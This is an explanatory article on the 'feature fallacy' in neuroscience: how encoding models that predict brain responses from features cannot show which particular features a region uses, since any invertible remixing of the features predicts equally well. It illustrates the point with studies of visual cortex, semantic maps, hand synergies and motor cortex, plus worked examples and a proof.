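# The feature fallacy: why predicting neural responses does not show which features a system uses

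## How a model is fitted to neural responses

Neuroscientists often study a brain area by trying to predict its activity with an encoding model. They describe each stimulus by a list of features, such as the edges in a picture or the meaning of a word, and predict the response of each neuron, or of each small cube of a brain scan, as a weighted sum of those features. When the predictions are accurate, researchers often conclude that the area encodes those features. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, call this conclusion the "feature fallacy", a name they take from the neuroscientist Jörn Diedrichsen. It is a fallacy because many different sets of features yield exactly the same weighted sums, and so the same predictions. A good fit therefore supports all of them equally and cannot show that the area uses the set the researchers chose.

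A recent example of the inference comes from work on scene-selective cortex, the regions of the human brain that respond more to pictures of places than of single objects. Lescroart and Gallant showed people videos of computer-rendered scenes and predicted the responses from the distance and orientation of the large surfaces in view. Their model predicted the responses better than one that used only two-dimensional features. The Gallant Lab's *Human scene-selective areas represent 3D configurations of surfaces* (2019) summarises the result as a fact about what these regions represent: "Scene-selective areas represent the distance to and orientation of large surfaces." Shafer-Skelton, Brady and Serences (2026), in *A 2D Gabor-wavelet baseline model out-performs a 3D surface model*, ran a similar comparison with still photographs and found that the two-dimensional model predicted better in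 all three scene regions they examined. They suggest that movement in the videos may have carried information about surfaces that the earlier two-dimensional model, which worked from still frames, could not capture.

Better experiments can in principle settle that dispute, because the models predict different things. The feature fallacy also covers rival models that predict the same thing, and more data of the same kind do not help to choose between them. The reason lies in what researchers fit and how they test it.

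### Responses, features and weights

Suppose an experiment measures P channels under K conditions. A channel is anything that gives one response per condition, such as a neuron or a voxel (one of the small cubes into which functional MRI divides the brain). A condition is one stimulus, movement or task. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, arrange the noise-free responses in a matrix U with K rows and P columns. Each column of U is an activity profile, the responses of one channel across all conditions. Each row is an activity pattern, the responses of all channels to one condition.

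A feature has one value for each condition. It therefore has the same form as an activity profile, a column of K numbers, and this is what allows a model to build profiles out of features. If there are Q features, their columns make up a matrix M with K rows and Q columns. The weights go into a matrix W with Q rows and P columns, so that each channel has its own column of weights. The encoding model is

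U = MW.

In a toy example with three images, the two features are the amounts of horizontal and vertical edge in each image. Voxel A has a weight of 1 on horizontal edge and 0.5 on vertical edge, and voxel B has weights of 0 and 3.

| | Horizontal edges (M) | Vertical edges (M) | Voxel A (U) | Voxel B (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Image 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Image 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |

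Voxel A's activity profile is (2, 1, 1.5). The activity pattern for image 2 is (1, 6).

Real feature sets are much larger. A familiar example uses Gabor filters, small patches of stripes that fade out towards their edges, each with a particular position, orientation and stripe width. Neurons at the first stages of visual cortex respond to images roughly as these filters do. In *Identifying natural images from human brain activity* (2008), Kay, Naselaris and colleagues used the filters to predict the fMRI responses of two people, both co-authors, to black-and-white photographs. For each combination of position, orientation and stripe width, they compared the photograph with two versions of the filter a quarter of a cycle apart, squared the two results, added them and took the square root. The result, called the contrast energy, is one feature. It measures how strongly stripes of that kind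 are present, regardless of exactly where the light and dark bars fall.

The final model used filters with five stripe widths, placed on grids of 1 × 1, 2 × 2, 4 × 4, 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 positions, for a total of 341. With eight orientations at each position, one feature for overall brightness and one constant, the model had 2,730 free parameters for each voxel.

The squaring and the square root make the features a nonlinear function of the image. These features are computed the same way for every voxel, and only the weights differ. Naselaris, Kay and colleagues defend this separation in *Encoding and decoding in fMRI* (2011). They argue that most of the interesting computations in the brain are nonlinear and so belong in the features, while the features that an area represents should have the simplest possible relation to its activity. This is reasonable, but the linear last step also allows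 different feature sets to produce the same predictions.

### Fitting the weights

Researchers know M because they chose the features. They have only an estimate of U, written Û, because every measurement adds noise. They need to find W.

Least squares takes each channel by itself and finds the weights that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and measured responses. The solution is

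Ŵ = (MᵀM)⁻¹MᵀÛ,

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. There is a geometric way to see this. Draw a space with one axis per condition, so that each measured activity profile is a point in it. All the profiles that the features can build, with any weights whatever, form a flat surface in that space, the span of the features. Least squares drops a perpendicular from the measured point to the surface, and the foot of the perpendicular is the prediction.

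This goes wrong when there are few conditions and many features. Kay and colleagues, for example, fitted 2,730 parameters per voxel using responses to 1,750 photographs. When there are more weights than conditions, the inverse in the formula does not exist, and infinitely many sets of weights can match the training responses perfectly, including their noise. A model that fits this noise will predict new responses badly. This is called overfitting, and it can also occur, though less severely, when conditions outnumber features.

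The usual remedy is ridge regression. It minimises the squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, and its solution is

Ŵ = (MᵀM + λI)⁻¹MᵀÛ,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At λ = 0 this is least squares. As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero. Researchers usually choose λ by setting aside part of the training data and seeing which value predicts that part best.

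If two features are identical and a channel's response equals either of them, weights of 1 and 0 fit perfectly, and so do 0 and 1, or 51 and −50. Least squares therefore has no unique solution. Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared weights, so it gives both features an equal weight of slightly under a half, which keeps that sum small while fitting almost as well. The equal split comes from the penalty rather than the data. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is an assumption about how the weights vary across channels, and Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte treat it as part of the hypothesis under test.

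Kay and colleagues controlled overfitting by early stopping instead. They started all the weights at zero, adjusted them in small steps to reduce the error, and stopped when the error on a set-aside fifth of the responses no longer fell. Like the ridge penalty, this keeps the weights small.

A model's overall fit can leave open which features matter, and Kriegeskorte and Douglas advise against inferring this from the fitted weights. A weight reflects what a feature contributes given all the other features in the model, and it can be large even if the feature by itself has no relation to the response. In their example, a voxel responds only to faces, and the model has no feature for faces. Several other features may then receive large weights because together they indicate settings in which faces tend to appear.

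### Testing the predictions

A flexible model can fit almost any data, so researchers judge it on data that were not used in the fitting. In cross-validation, they divide the measurements into parts, often separate scanner runs. They fit the weights on all parts but one, predict the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. They then average the prediction scores.

Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte describe two scores, R² and the correlation r between predicted and measured responses. For channels with a mean of zero, R² is 1 minus the ratio of the summed squared prediction errors to the summed squared responses. The correlation does not depend on overall scale, so if every prediction is twice the measured response, r is 1 but R² is 0.

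How demanding the test is depends heavily on the held-out data. The least demanding test uses new measurements of the same conditions. That is enough when the conditions cover everything of interest, as in a study of how motor cortex represents the five fingers of a hand, but it is a weak test for vision. A model could have one feature per photograph, equal to 1 for that photograph and 0 for all others. Its weights would store the training responses, so it would predict a second round of responses to the same photographs about as well as the first round allows, but it would give no prediction for a new photograph.

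A harder test uses new conditions of the same kind. Kay and colleagues tested their Gabor model on 120 photographs that they had not used for fitting. To predict the response to a new photograph, the model has to compute the photograph's feature values, and the fitted weights have to relate those values to the response as they did before. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe an even harder test, in which the new images come from a different population, as when researchers fit a model to photographs and test it on drawings. They hold that claims about a model should extend only as far as its predictions have generalised.

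Harder tests eliminate many bad models, but they do not resolve the ambiguity behind the feature fallacy. If each feature in either of two sets is a fixed weighted sum of the features in the other, that relationship holds for new images as well as those used for fitting. With least-squares weights, the two sets will therefore predict responses equally well for both groups of images.

Even a perfect model would make some errors, because the same photograph evokes a somewhat different response each time. The noise ceiling is the highest score any model could reach given that variation. For example, if half the variance in a channel's responses is noise, R² cannot on average exceed 0.5. Researchers estimate the ceiling by presenting the same photographs repeatedly. Kay and colleagues showed each test photograph 13 times and estimated the ceiling by simulation. They averaged a random sample of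 the responses to one photograph and treated the result as the measured pattern. They then used similar averages of real responses to each candidate photograph in place of the model's predictions. The ceiling was the share of simulations in which the right photograph matched best, since only noise could produce an error.

The ceiling is a much better standard than statistical significance, which even a poor model can reach if it has enough parameters. But models with different features can reach the ceiling in the same data set, so reaching it does not settle which features a region represents. This is a problem for the strongest form of the inference to features, which the ceiling has encouraged: Naselaris and colleagues argue that once a model explains all the variance that is not noise, its features are "a complete list of all features represented" in the region. For example, *Deep Supervised,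 but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, a 2014 study, tested many feature sets on human early visual cortex by comparing how dissimilar the activity patterns for different images were. Several sets of Gabor-like features reached the ceiling, and so did quite different sets, including one that used only the objects' silhouettes. These models may not be equally good, since cleaner data would raise the ceiling and might separate them.

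### Decoding, and artificial networks

A decoding model runs in the opposite direction, predicting a feature from an activity pattern. The prediction is usually a weighted sum of the channels. A typical linear decoder takes a pattern of voxel responses and returns "cat" or "dog". If it succeeds on new data, the region contains information that a weighted sum can use to distinguish the two.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that a decoder should be able to tell one particular photograph of a cat from one of a dog even from responses in the retina, because the two images produce different patterns there. To show that a region separates cats from dogs in general, the decoder has to succeed with animals it was not fitted to. Naselaris and colleagues add that any number of features may be decodable from a region, so even an accurate decoding result cannot give a full list of them. They think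 encoding models can do better, because an encoding model is meant to account for all the activity, and it can reach a point where no variance is left to explain.

Researchers can also use an encoding model for decoding. Kay and colleagues used their Gabor model to predict the activity pattern for each of 120 test photographs, then picked the photograph whose predicted pattern correlated best with the measured one. They identified 92% of the photographs correctly for one person and 72% for the other, compared with 0.8% expected from guessing. The model's features affect this result only through the predicted patterns, so any other feature set that produced the same patterns would have given the same result.

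The same analysis applies to artificial neural networks, where the units are the channels, the inputs are the conditions, and the activations fill the matrix U. *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations* (Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, 2019) discusses such networks as models of the brain, in which case the units of a layer supply the features in M and the cortex supplies U. A researcher who wants to know what a network itself represents puts the network's own activations in U, and then faces the same question about which features they express. Networks are far easier to measure than brains, since one can record every unit and usually get the same response to the same input every time, but cleaner measurements do not help distinguish two equivalent feature sets.

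A linear probe is a linear decoder that researchers train to read a property, such as the grammatical number of a noun, from a network's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions in activation space and rebuilds each activation pattern from only a few of them. Researchers often interpret these directions as the first network's features.

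## The case for reading features off a successful model

Researchers who infer features from a good fit know that regression is flexible, but they argue that the hard part of an encoding model comes before the regression. Naselaris and colleagues describe the model as a sequence of three spaces. A photograph is a point in an input space, with one axis per pixel. The model maps it to a point in a feature space, with one axis per feature, and then to a point in an activity space, with one axis per voxel. Naselaris and colleagues call a feature space "linearizing" if responses are a weighted sum of its features, even though the responses depend on the pixels in a complicated way.

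This is a real test, as photographic negatives illustrate. Suppose a voxel responds equally to a striped pattern and to its negative, as many cells in early visual cortex roughly do. If pixel values are measured from mid-grey, the negative reverses the sign of every pixel, and therefore of any weighted sum of pixels. No choice of weights can then make both images raise the predicted response by the same amount. Contrast energy, the Gabor feature that Kay and colleagues used, involves squaring, so it is the same for both images. A linear fit to contrast energy can therefore predict the voxel's equal responses, which a linear fit to pixels cannot do with any amount of data.

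The argument depends on keeping the last step simple. Naselaris and colleagues explain why with a decoding example. A sufficiently powerful nonlinear classifier could tell faces from houses using activity in the retina, but that would not mean the retina represents those categories explicitly, because the classifier would be performing computations that the brain performs over several later stages. Similarly, an encoding model with a very flexible last step could predict almost any visual area from pixels, and its success would not show whether pixels were the right features.

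On this view, each feature space is a hypothesis about what a region represents, and testing its predictions on new data can rule it out. In a 2009 study that Naselaris and colleagues describe, researchers fitted two models to every voxel, one with Gabor features and one with scene-category labels. The Gabor model predicted well in early visual areas, and the category model predicted well in higher ones. If regression could make any sensible set of features fit any visual area, each model should have predicted well in both.

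### What decoding leaves open

Supporters of encoding models also argue that the main alternative is worse. Naselaris and Kay (2015), in *Resolving Ambiguities of MVPA Using Explicit Models of Representation*, make this case against multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA), or decoding from many voxels at once. In their example, a decoder identifies the genre of film someone is watching from activity in a brain region. The region may represent genre, but genres also differ in other ways, such as how much movement they contain and how often faces fill the screen. The decoder could therefore succeed even if the region represented only movement.

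Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, approaching decoding from philosophy, reach a similar conclusion. They define the "decoder's dictum" as the principle that being able to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence about what the activity represents, and they argue that the dictum is false.

To use encoding models, researchers have to explicitly define movement, faces and genre as separate sets of features, with a value for every moment of film, and test which set best predicts the activity. The comparison is fair in one important respect, because every model predicts the same measurements. Decoders are harder to compare, as Naselaris and colleagues point out, because a decoder of categories is scored by the percentage of correct answers, while a decoder of a continuous quantity is scored by something like a correlation.

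The experiment also needs stimuli in which the properties don't always occur together. Naselaris and colleagues criticise the conventional design, in which researchers choose a few kinds of stimulus to test a single hypothesis, because it makes other feature spaces difficult or impossible to test. They recommend natural scenes, which researchers can describe using Gabor features, scene categories or anything in between.

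This argument works for properties that merely tend to occur together. Movement and faces may go together across genres, but a car chase with no faces in view separates them. It does not work for two sets of features that are fixed weighted sums of each other, because no film could separate those.

### Three claims about a feature

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "represents", which can stand for claims of very different strength.

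The weakest claim is that an area carries information about a feature. This means only that someone who knew the area's activity could use some method, however complicated, to guess the feature's value better than chance. The retina carries information about faces and houses in this sense.

A stronger claim is that the feature lies in the span of the area's activity profiles, meaning that some weighted sum of the channels reproduces it. A downstream neuron could compute such a sum from its inputs, so the claim is relevant to how the brain works. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte call a representation explicit when another area can read the variable out directly by a biologically plausible mechanism. Their simplest example is a weighted sum.

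The strongest claim is that the feature is one of the components that make up the area's activity. If so, a description using other features with the same span would be wrong, even if it predicted every response.

A successful encoding model shows that the profiles are weighted sums of the features. The claim about span is the converse, that the features are weighted sums of the profiles, and a successful model does not quite establish even that. In the earlier toy example, voxel A had weights of 1 and 0.5 on horizontal and vertical edges, and voxel B had weights of 0 and 3. Both features are in the span of the profiles, because a third of voxel B's response gives the amount of vertical edge, and voxel A's response minus a sixth of voxel B's gives the amount of horizontal edge. If voxel B instead had weights of 2 and 1, double voxel A's, the model would still predict both voxels perfectly.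 But both would respond only to the horizontal amount plus half the vertical amount, and no weighted sum of their responses could separate the two features. A good fit therefore supports the claim about span only if the weights differ enough from one channel to another.

### Semantic maps of the cortex

The best-known work in this tradition is a 2012 study by Huth, Nishimoto and colleagues, *A Continuous Semantic Space Describes the Representation of Thousands of Object and Action Categories*. Five men, three of them authors, watched two hours of film clips in an fMRI scanner. One observer labelled the objects and actions in each second of film with 1,364 terms from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. The hierarchy implied another 341 broader terms, since a clip showing a wolf also shows a canine, a carnivore and a mammal. This gave 1,705 features, each equal to 1 when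 the category was present and 0 otherwise. The researchers used regularised regression to fit a weight for every category in every voxel.

They tested the model on separate film clips. It significantly predicted responses in 22% of cortical voxels, and in 8% of voxels it explained at least a fifth of the variance that was not noise. When Huth and colleagues used the predictions to identify which film segment a person had watched, they were right 76% of the time on average, compared with 1.9% by chance. This is strong evidence that activity across much of the cortex carries information about what is in a film, but it falls far short of the "complete list" of features that Naselaris and colleagues hope for.

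To make their famous maps, Huth and colleagues then applied principal component analysis to the weights. This method finds the direction along which the weights vary most across voxels, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Each direction is a mixture of all 1,705 categories. To check whether the directions only reflected which things tend to appear together in films, the researchers ran the same analysis on the film labels as a control. Between six and eight directions per person explained more of the variation in the weights than the control did. Four directions were shared across most participants and explained 19% of the variation on average, compared with 10% for the first four from the control.

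Huth and colleagues then compared the four shared directions with nine dimensions drawn from earlier work and their own hypotheses. The strongest direction best matched the contrast between things that move, such as people and vehicles, and things that do not. The next three best matched social versus non-social categories, civilisation versus nature, and biological versus non-biological categories. They conclude that the brain represents categories in "a continuous semantic space that reflects category similarity".

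The central conclusion of Huth and colleagues mostly avoids the feature fallacy, because it concerns a space rather than the axes that describe it. They allow that a meaningful dimension may be spread across several components instead of matching a single one. They also tested whether their four-dimensional space varies more smoothly across the cortex than 1,000 random four-dimensional spaces, and for nearby voxels it did in all five people. That result supports their choice of space without assuming that the brain itself uses "social" or "civilisation" as a component.

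The study supports the claim that a few broad mixtures of categories lie roughly in the span of cortical activity. It does not support the same claim for each of the 1,705 categories, because the weights varied reliably in only a handful of directions. There are probably more directions to find. Film identification fell from 76% to 49% when the researchers used only the four shared directions, and none of the four captured the real-world size of objects, which the researchers think the brain represents.

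Huth and colleagues found that a graded scale of animacy, running from people through other mammals down to invertebrates, matched the strongest component well, while a simple division into animals and non-animals appeared only on the fourth. They infer that the graded scale is more important to the brain. This inference depends on how much the weights vary in a given direction, not just on the space they span, but it still does not show that animacy is one of the brain's components.

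Correlated properties are a more ordinary problem. A voxel that appears to respond to talking may really respond to mouths. Regression can separate the two with enough data, but the authors accept that two hours of film may not be enough to separate them fully. They also think their space probably mixes visual and conceptual features. People and animals may produce similar activity because both have hair, or because both move by themselves.

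Adding the 341 broader categories increased the number of significantly predicted voxels by 10–20%, but this better fit does not show that the brain has a separate feature for "canine". If a clip shows only one kind of canine at a time, the "canine" feature is just the sum of the features for the different kinds, so it adds almost nothing to the span. Huth and colleagues suggest that the fit improved because the broader categories allow rare ones to share information with their neighbours in WordNet.

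### Hand synergies

Some researchers who study hand movement make a much more direct claim about components, proposing that the nervous system uses them. A hand's many joints tend to move together. *Comparison of synergy patterns between the right and left hand* reviews evidence that three combinations of joint movements, known as synergies and found by principal component analysis, account for around 70–90% of the variance in finger movements. Under the proposal, the nervous system sets a weight for each synergy instead of controlling every joint separately.

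Leo, Handjaras and colleagues (2016), in *A synergy-based hand control is encoded in human motor cortical areas*, used fMRI to look for synergies in the brain while people made grasping movements towards virtual objects. A model based on synergies used brain activity to tell the movements apart better than models based on muscle activity or individual fingers. They inferred, as the title states, that the motor cortex encodes control of the hand by synergies.

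A few synergies can span only some hand postures, so the comparison suggests that motor cortical activity follows the main ways in which the whole hand changes shape. The evidence is much weaker for the proposal that the brain controls the hand by adjusting these particular synergies. Principal component analysis makes its components uncorrelated and orders them by variance, and there is no obvious reason why the motor cortex should do the same. Three linearly independent mixtures of the first three synergies would describe exactly the same postures and, with least-squares weights, would predict brain activity equally well. Muscles and fingers are reasonable rivals, but predicting better than they do doesn't show that the brain adjusts these synergies rather than mixtures of them.

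### Rotations in motor cortex

Kriegeskorte and Douglas call the fallacy "arguably somewhat persistent" in neuroscience, citing Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), *Neural population dynamics during reaching*. They do not say which inference in that paper they mean, and the charge is harder to support than it seems.

Churchland and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys as they reached for targets. On the traditional view, the activity of each neuron reflects some property of the movement, such as its direction or speed. The researchers found instead that the activity of the population as a whole contained a brief, strong oscillation, even though a reach is not a rhythmic movement. The critical study *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics* gives their model as

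Ẋ = M_skew X,

where X is the state of the population at one moment and Ẋ is the rate at which it is changing. M_skew is a matrix that changes sign when its rows and columns trade places. The effect is that the state always moves at right angles to its current position, like the tip of a clock hand, and so it rotates.

This paper is partly an argument against reading features off a fit. Churchland and colleagues hold that neurons "display 'tuning' only incidentally", so a good fit between a neuron's activity and the speed of the hand would not show that the neuron encodes speed. Kriegeskorte and Douglas may even be citing the paper for this criticism. The rotation also doesn't depend on a choice of features, because if one turns the axes within the plane of rotation, the state still goes round at the same speed.

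The charge fits a different part of the work better. *Columbia University Irving Medical Center's Neural Rhythms Drive Reaching Movements*, a summary of the study, describes the muscle activity behind a reach as "always the sum of two underlying rhythms". This could be a claim about span, meaning only that two rhythms are enough to reproduce the muscle activity, or a claim about components, meaning that the motor system generates those two rhythms and adds them together. A good fit cannot establish the claim about components, because other pairs of signals with the same span would add up to the same muscle activity.

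Later work has mostly disputed what causes the rotations. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, simulated neurons that simply followed the hand's velocity, each with its own delay. These neurons also produced rotations, so rotations alone do not refute the traditional view. The researchers then shuffled the data between reaching conditions, separately for each neuron, while preserving the overall relationships between neurons. The rotations in the velocity simulation did not depend specifically on how the conditions were arranged, and the researchers conclude that a dynamical system explains the real recordings better. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* instead attributes the rotations to waves of activity that move through the neurons. These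 accounts can make different predictions, so better experiments could decide between them.

### Current practice

Researchers still use the method that Naselaris and colleagues described. *Contrastive learning to fine-tune feature extraction models for the visual cortex* describes the same two stages, a fixed nonlinear calculation of features and then a linear fit for each voxel. It also notes that a region's supposed role can guide the choice of features.

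Some recent work is about whole groups of features. Jung (2025) predicted the brain activity of people watching a one-hour nature documentary from four sets of features: the film's actions, agents, scenes and low-level visual motion. The study fitted all four sets together by banded ridge regression, which gives each set its own penalty. Each set predicted activity in the expected areas, and the action features predicted activity more widely. The conclusion is about actions as a group and cannot show which individual action features the brain uses, because rotating those features among themselves would leave every prediction unchanged.

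## Why feature sets with the same span predict equally well

Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte write that encoding models, even when they fit well, "do not support inferences about the particular feature set generating a representation". In their view, a study that fits its weights by least squares compares the spans of feature sets, and a list of features is only one way to describe a span. They think a region's function depends much more on what other neurons can read from its activity than on which of its neurons respond in which way.

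The name "feature fallacy" comes from Diedrichsen's chapter "Representational models and the feature fallacy". The chapter is dated 2018 in Kriegeskorte and Douglas's reference list and 2019 in the documentation of the PCM Toolbox, a software package for comparing models of this kind. The book that contains it, the sixth edition of *The Cognitive Neurosciences*, edited by Poeppel, Mangun and Gazzaniga, came out in April 2020. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte had published the argument by 2017.

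### The proof

The encoding model is U = MW, where M holds Q features and W holds their weights. Take any matrix L with Q rows and Q columns that has an inverse. Multiplying L by its inverse gives the identity matrix, which changes nothing, so

MW = M(LL⁻¹)W = (ML)(L⁻¹W).

The matrix ML is a new feature set. Each new feature is a weighted sum of the old ones, with coefficients from one column of L. With the weights L⁻¹W, the new features give exactly the same responses as the old features M with the weights W.

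This shows only that suitable weights exist for the new features. Least squares also finds them. Putting ML in place of M in the least-squares formula gives the predictions

ML(LᵀMᵀML)⁻¹LᵀMᵀÛ = MLL⁻¹(MᵀM)⁻¹(Lᵀ)⁻¹LᵀMᵀÛ = M(MᵀM)⁻¹MᵀÛ,

and the last expression is the prediction from the original features. In geometric terms, the prediction is the point in the span closest to the measured profile, which depends on the span alone.

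The matrices also cancel for new images, so cross-validation cannot distinguish the two feature sets. If M* holds the old features for those images, the new features are M*L, and the prediction is M*LL⁻¹Ŵ = M*Ŵ.

The family of equivalent sets is large. If the Q features are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, every other independent set with the same span equals ML for exactly one invertible matrix L. The Q² entries of L can vary freely as long as L stays invertible. Q of these degrees of freedom only rescale the features, and the other Q² − Q mix them. The Gabor model of Kay and colleagues had 2,730 weights per voxel, so if its features are independent over all possible photographs, its family has about 7.5 million free parameters.

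Feature sets of different sizes can have the same span. Adding a feature that is a weighted sum of the others does not change the span, so the least-squares predictions stay the same.

### Three feature sets for three images

Suppose an experiment has three images: horizontal stripes, vertical stripes, and both superimposed. Three researchers each describe the images with two features.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
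|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 10 | 0 | 6 | −8 | 1 | 0 |
| Vertical | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 10 | 5 | 10 | −5 | 1 | 1 |

Set A measures the amount of each kind of stripe. Set C measures the same two amounts in different units. Set B mixes the two features of set A. B1 is 0.6 times A1 plus 0.8 times A2, and B2 is −0.8 times A1 plus 0.6 times A2.

In every column, the third number is the sum of the first two, and the same is true of any weighted sum of the columns. Each set can also produce every profile with this property. All three sets therefore have the same span, a plane in the three-dimensional space of activity profiles.

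Now take three voxels whose profiles lie in that plane. Each set fits all of them perfectly, with these weights:

| | Profile | Weights on A1, A2 | Weights on B1, B2 | Weights on C1, C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel 1 | (10, 10, 20) | 1, 2 | 2.2, 0.4 | 10, 10 |
| Voxel 2 | (20, 5, 25) | 2, 1 | 2, −1 | 20, 5 |
| Voxel 3 | (6, 4, 10) | 0.6, 0.8 | 1, 0 | 6, 4 |

A researcher might colour each voxel on a map of the brain by which feature has the larger weight. With set A, that is the second feature for voxels 1 and 3 and the first for voxel 2. With set B, it is the first feature for all three, and voxel 3 appears to respond to nothing else. With set C, neither feature has the larger weight for voxel 1. The maps differ at every voxel except voxel 2, although the voxels and the predictions are the same.

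Giving all the features the same length would remove the disagreement between A and C, which differ only in units, but it would not help with B. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte warn about such maps in particular, because "very different maps can emerge" from a rotated set of features. They cite the synergy study by Leo and colleagues as one case where it is tempting to read meaning into the features.

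Some properties of a map are the same whichever equivalent feature set is used. If two voxels have the same weights as each other in one set, they also match in the others, so the map still shows which voxels respond alike. Weights that change gradually across the cortex in one set also change gradually in the others. A smooth gradient therefore gives information about how responses are arranged, but it is poor evidence that the brain uses the feature the researcher mapped.

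### Tuning curves with two peaks

Gardner and Liu (2019), in *Inverted Encoding Models Reconstruct an Arbitrary Model Response, Not the Stimulus*, demonstrated the problem on simulated data, where they knew the neurons' tuning. They built 100 voxels from neurons that each preferred a single orientation, and simulated responses to eight orientations, with 27 presentations of each. They then fitted two encoding models with eight features each, one whose features had a single peak, like the neurons, and one whose features had two peaks about 67° apart. They had made the two-peaked features by mixing the single-peaked ones with an invertible matrix, so the two models explained exactly the same amount of variance, even though no neuron had two peaks.

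They were criticizing a method called the inverted encoding model. Researchers first fit the weights, then use them in reverse to estimate each feature's value from new voxel responses. These estimates resemble a neuron's tuning curve when plotted against orientation, and researchers have used them to describe how a population represents a stimulus. In the simulation, the two-peaked model gave a two-peaked curve when noise was low and a single-peaked one when noise was high. Someone comparing the two curves could conclude that the representation had changed shape, when only the noise had changed.

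In *The Importance of Considering Model Choices When Interpreting Results in Computational Neuroimaging*, Sprague, Boynton and Serences (2019) accept the mathematics but object to the word "arbitrary". They argue that once researchers have chosen and reported a well-motivated set of features, the data determine a unique result, which anyone who knows the features can interpret. They point out that the same ambiguity affects ordinary methods that nobody calls arbitrary. For example, researchers can describe the part of the visual field that drives a neuron by its weight at each location or, without losing any information, as a sum of wave patterns.

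Their other example is an experiment in which people press a button with the left or right hand. Swapping the two columns of the model swaps the two weights, and a researcher who knows about the swap can relabel them. This example is too easy because it changes only the order of the features. Suppose one researcher uses "left press" and "right press", and another uses "any press" and "left minus right". A voxel with weights of 3 and 1 in the first model has weights of 2 and 1 in the second. Either pair can be converted into the other, but this does not show whether the brain controls the hands separately or combines a general signal for movement with a signal for side.

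Sprague and colleagues do not claim to settle questions of that kind. They describe a result from an inverted model as "one possible depiction of a population representation", and they think the method is most useful for comparing experimental conditions. In their simulation, responses were 1.8 times as large in one condition as in the other, and the method recovered the increase with both single-peaked and two-peaked features. This is a good defence of using the method for such comparisons, because if every response grows by a factor of 1.8, so does every estimated feature value, whatever features one uses. But a finding that attention increases one feature and not another would depend on the choice of features, because a different mixture of them could spread the same change over both.

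The problem also appears in memory research. *Encoding modelling for working memory research* reports that encoding models of many different shapes can fit the representation of remembered stimuli and treats this as a case of the feature fallacy.

### Correlated features are a different problem

Researchers who work with regression already know that weights are unreliable when features are correlated, and it is easy to mistake the feature fallacy for this familiar warning. Suppose two features have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is ρ. With independent noise of variance σ² on each response, the variance of each least-squares weight is

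σ² / (1 − ρ²).

At ρ = 0.99, this is about 50 times the variance for features at right angles. The estimated weight may shift from one feature to the other between experiments. Averaging 50 times as many measurements offsets the extra variance, and using new stimuli in which the features occur separately also helps. As long as ρ is not exactly 1 or −1, there is a correct pair of weights, and we can find it with enough data.

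The striped-image example has no noise, and each set has exactly one correct pair of weights. The data still don't determine which set to use, and averaging can't change that.

Making the features uncorrelated does not solve the problem either. The features (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, 2) are at right angles and span the same plane as sets A, B and C. With these features, voxel 1 has weights of 0 and 10, so it now seems to respond to only one feature. Infinitely many other pairs of features at right angles also span the plane.

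Kriegeskorte and Douglas treat the two problems separately. Their advice to avoid interpreting weights is sensible when features are correlated, but it cannot help anyone choose between equivalent feature sets, because those sets predict equally well.

### What a good fit rules out

The fit of sets A, B and C is still informative, because their common span contains only profiles in which the response to both kinds of stripe together equals the sum of the responses to each alone. Real voxels could easily violate this. For example, a voxel might respond no more strongly to the combined image than to either kind of stripe alone, with a profile of (10, 10, 10). The closest profile in the span is about (6.7, 6.7, 13.3), so all three sets would make the same wrong prediction. If many voxels reliably responded this way, all three sets would fit poorly.

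Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte describe a span as dividing possible profiles from impossible ones. Noise can push a measured profile out of the span even when the model is right, so a single voxel outside it is weak evidence against the model. If a profile consistently falls outside the span across repeated measurements, that is evidence against every feature set with that span.

An experiment can therefore distinguish between models with different spans. Consider a rival model with the features (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 0). In its span, the response to the combined image is the average of the other two responses. The model fits the profile (10, 10, 10) exactly, but voxel 1 has the profile (10, 10, 20), and the model's best prediction for it is about (13.3, 13.3, 13.3). With enough voxels, the experiment can show whether responses add or average. If they add, the researcher has learned something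 about how the region combines stripes, and can express that finding equally well with set A, B or C.

### Too many features

The adding and averaging models make different predictions because each has fewer features than there are images. But their planes cross in a line, and both models perfectly fit any voxel whose profile lies on that line, such as (10, −10, 0). As the number of features grows, the spans must overlap more. With K conditions, two Q-dimensional spans share at least 2Q − K dimensions. For example, with 20 conditions and 15 independent features in each model, the spans share at least 10 dimensions.

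When the number of independent features reaches the number of conditions, their span contains every possible profile. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte call such a model saturated. With a third feature, (0, 0, 1), either the adding or the averaging model can fit any three responses, including pure noise. The two models then make identical predictions for repeated measurements of the same images. When Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte simulated choosing between saturated models, the results were no better than chance. If researchers first subtract each channel's mean response, one fewer independent feature than there are conditions is enough to saturate a model.

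To avoid this, researchers often keep only a few principal components of each model. Leo and colleagues kept five of about 20 possible hand synergies because five explained 90% of the variance in the movements. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte call such cut-offs somewhat arbitrary, but the choice of cut-off determines how much the rival spans overlap.

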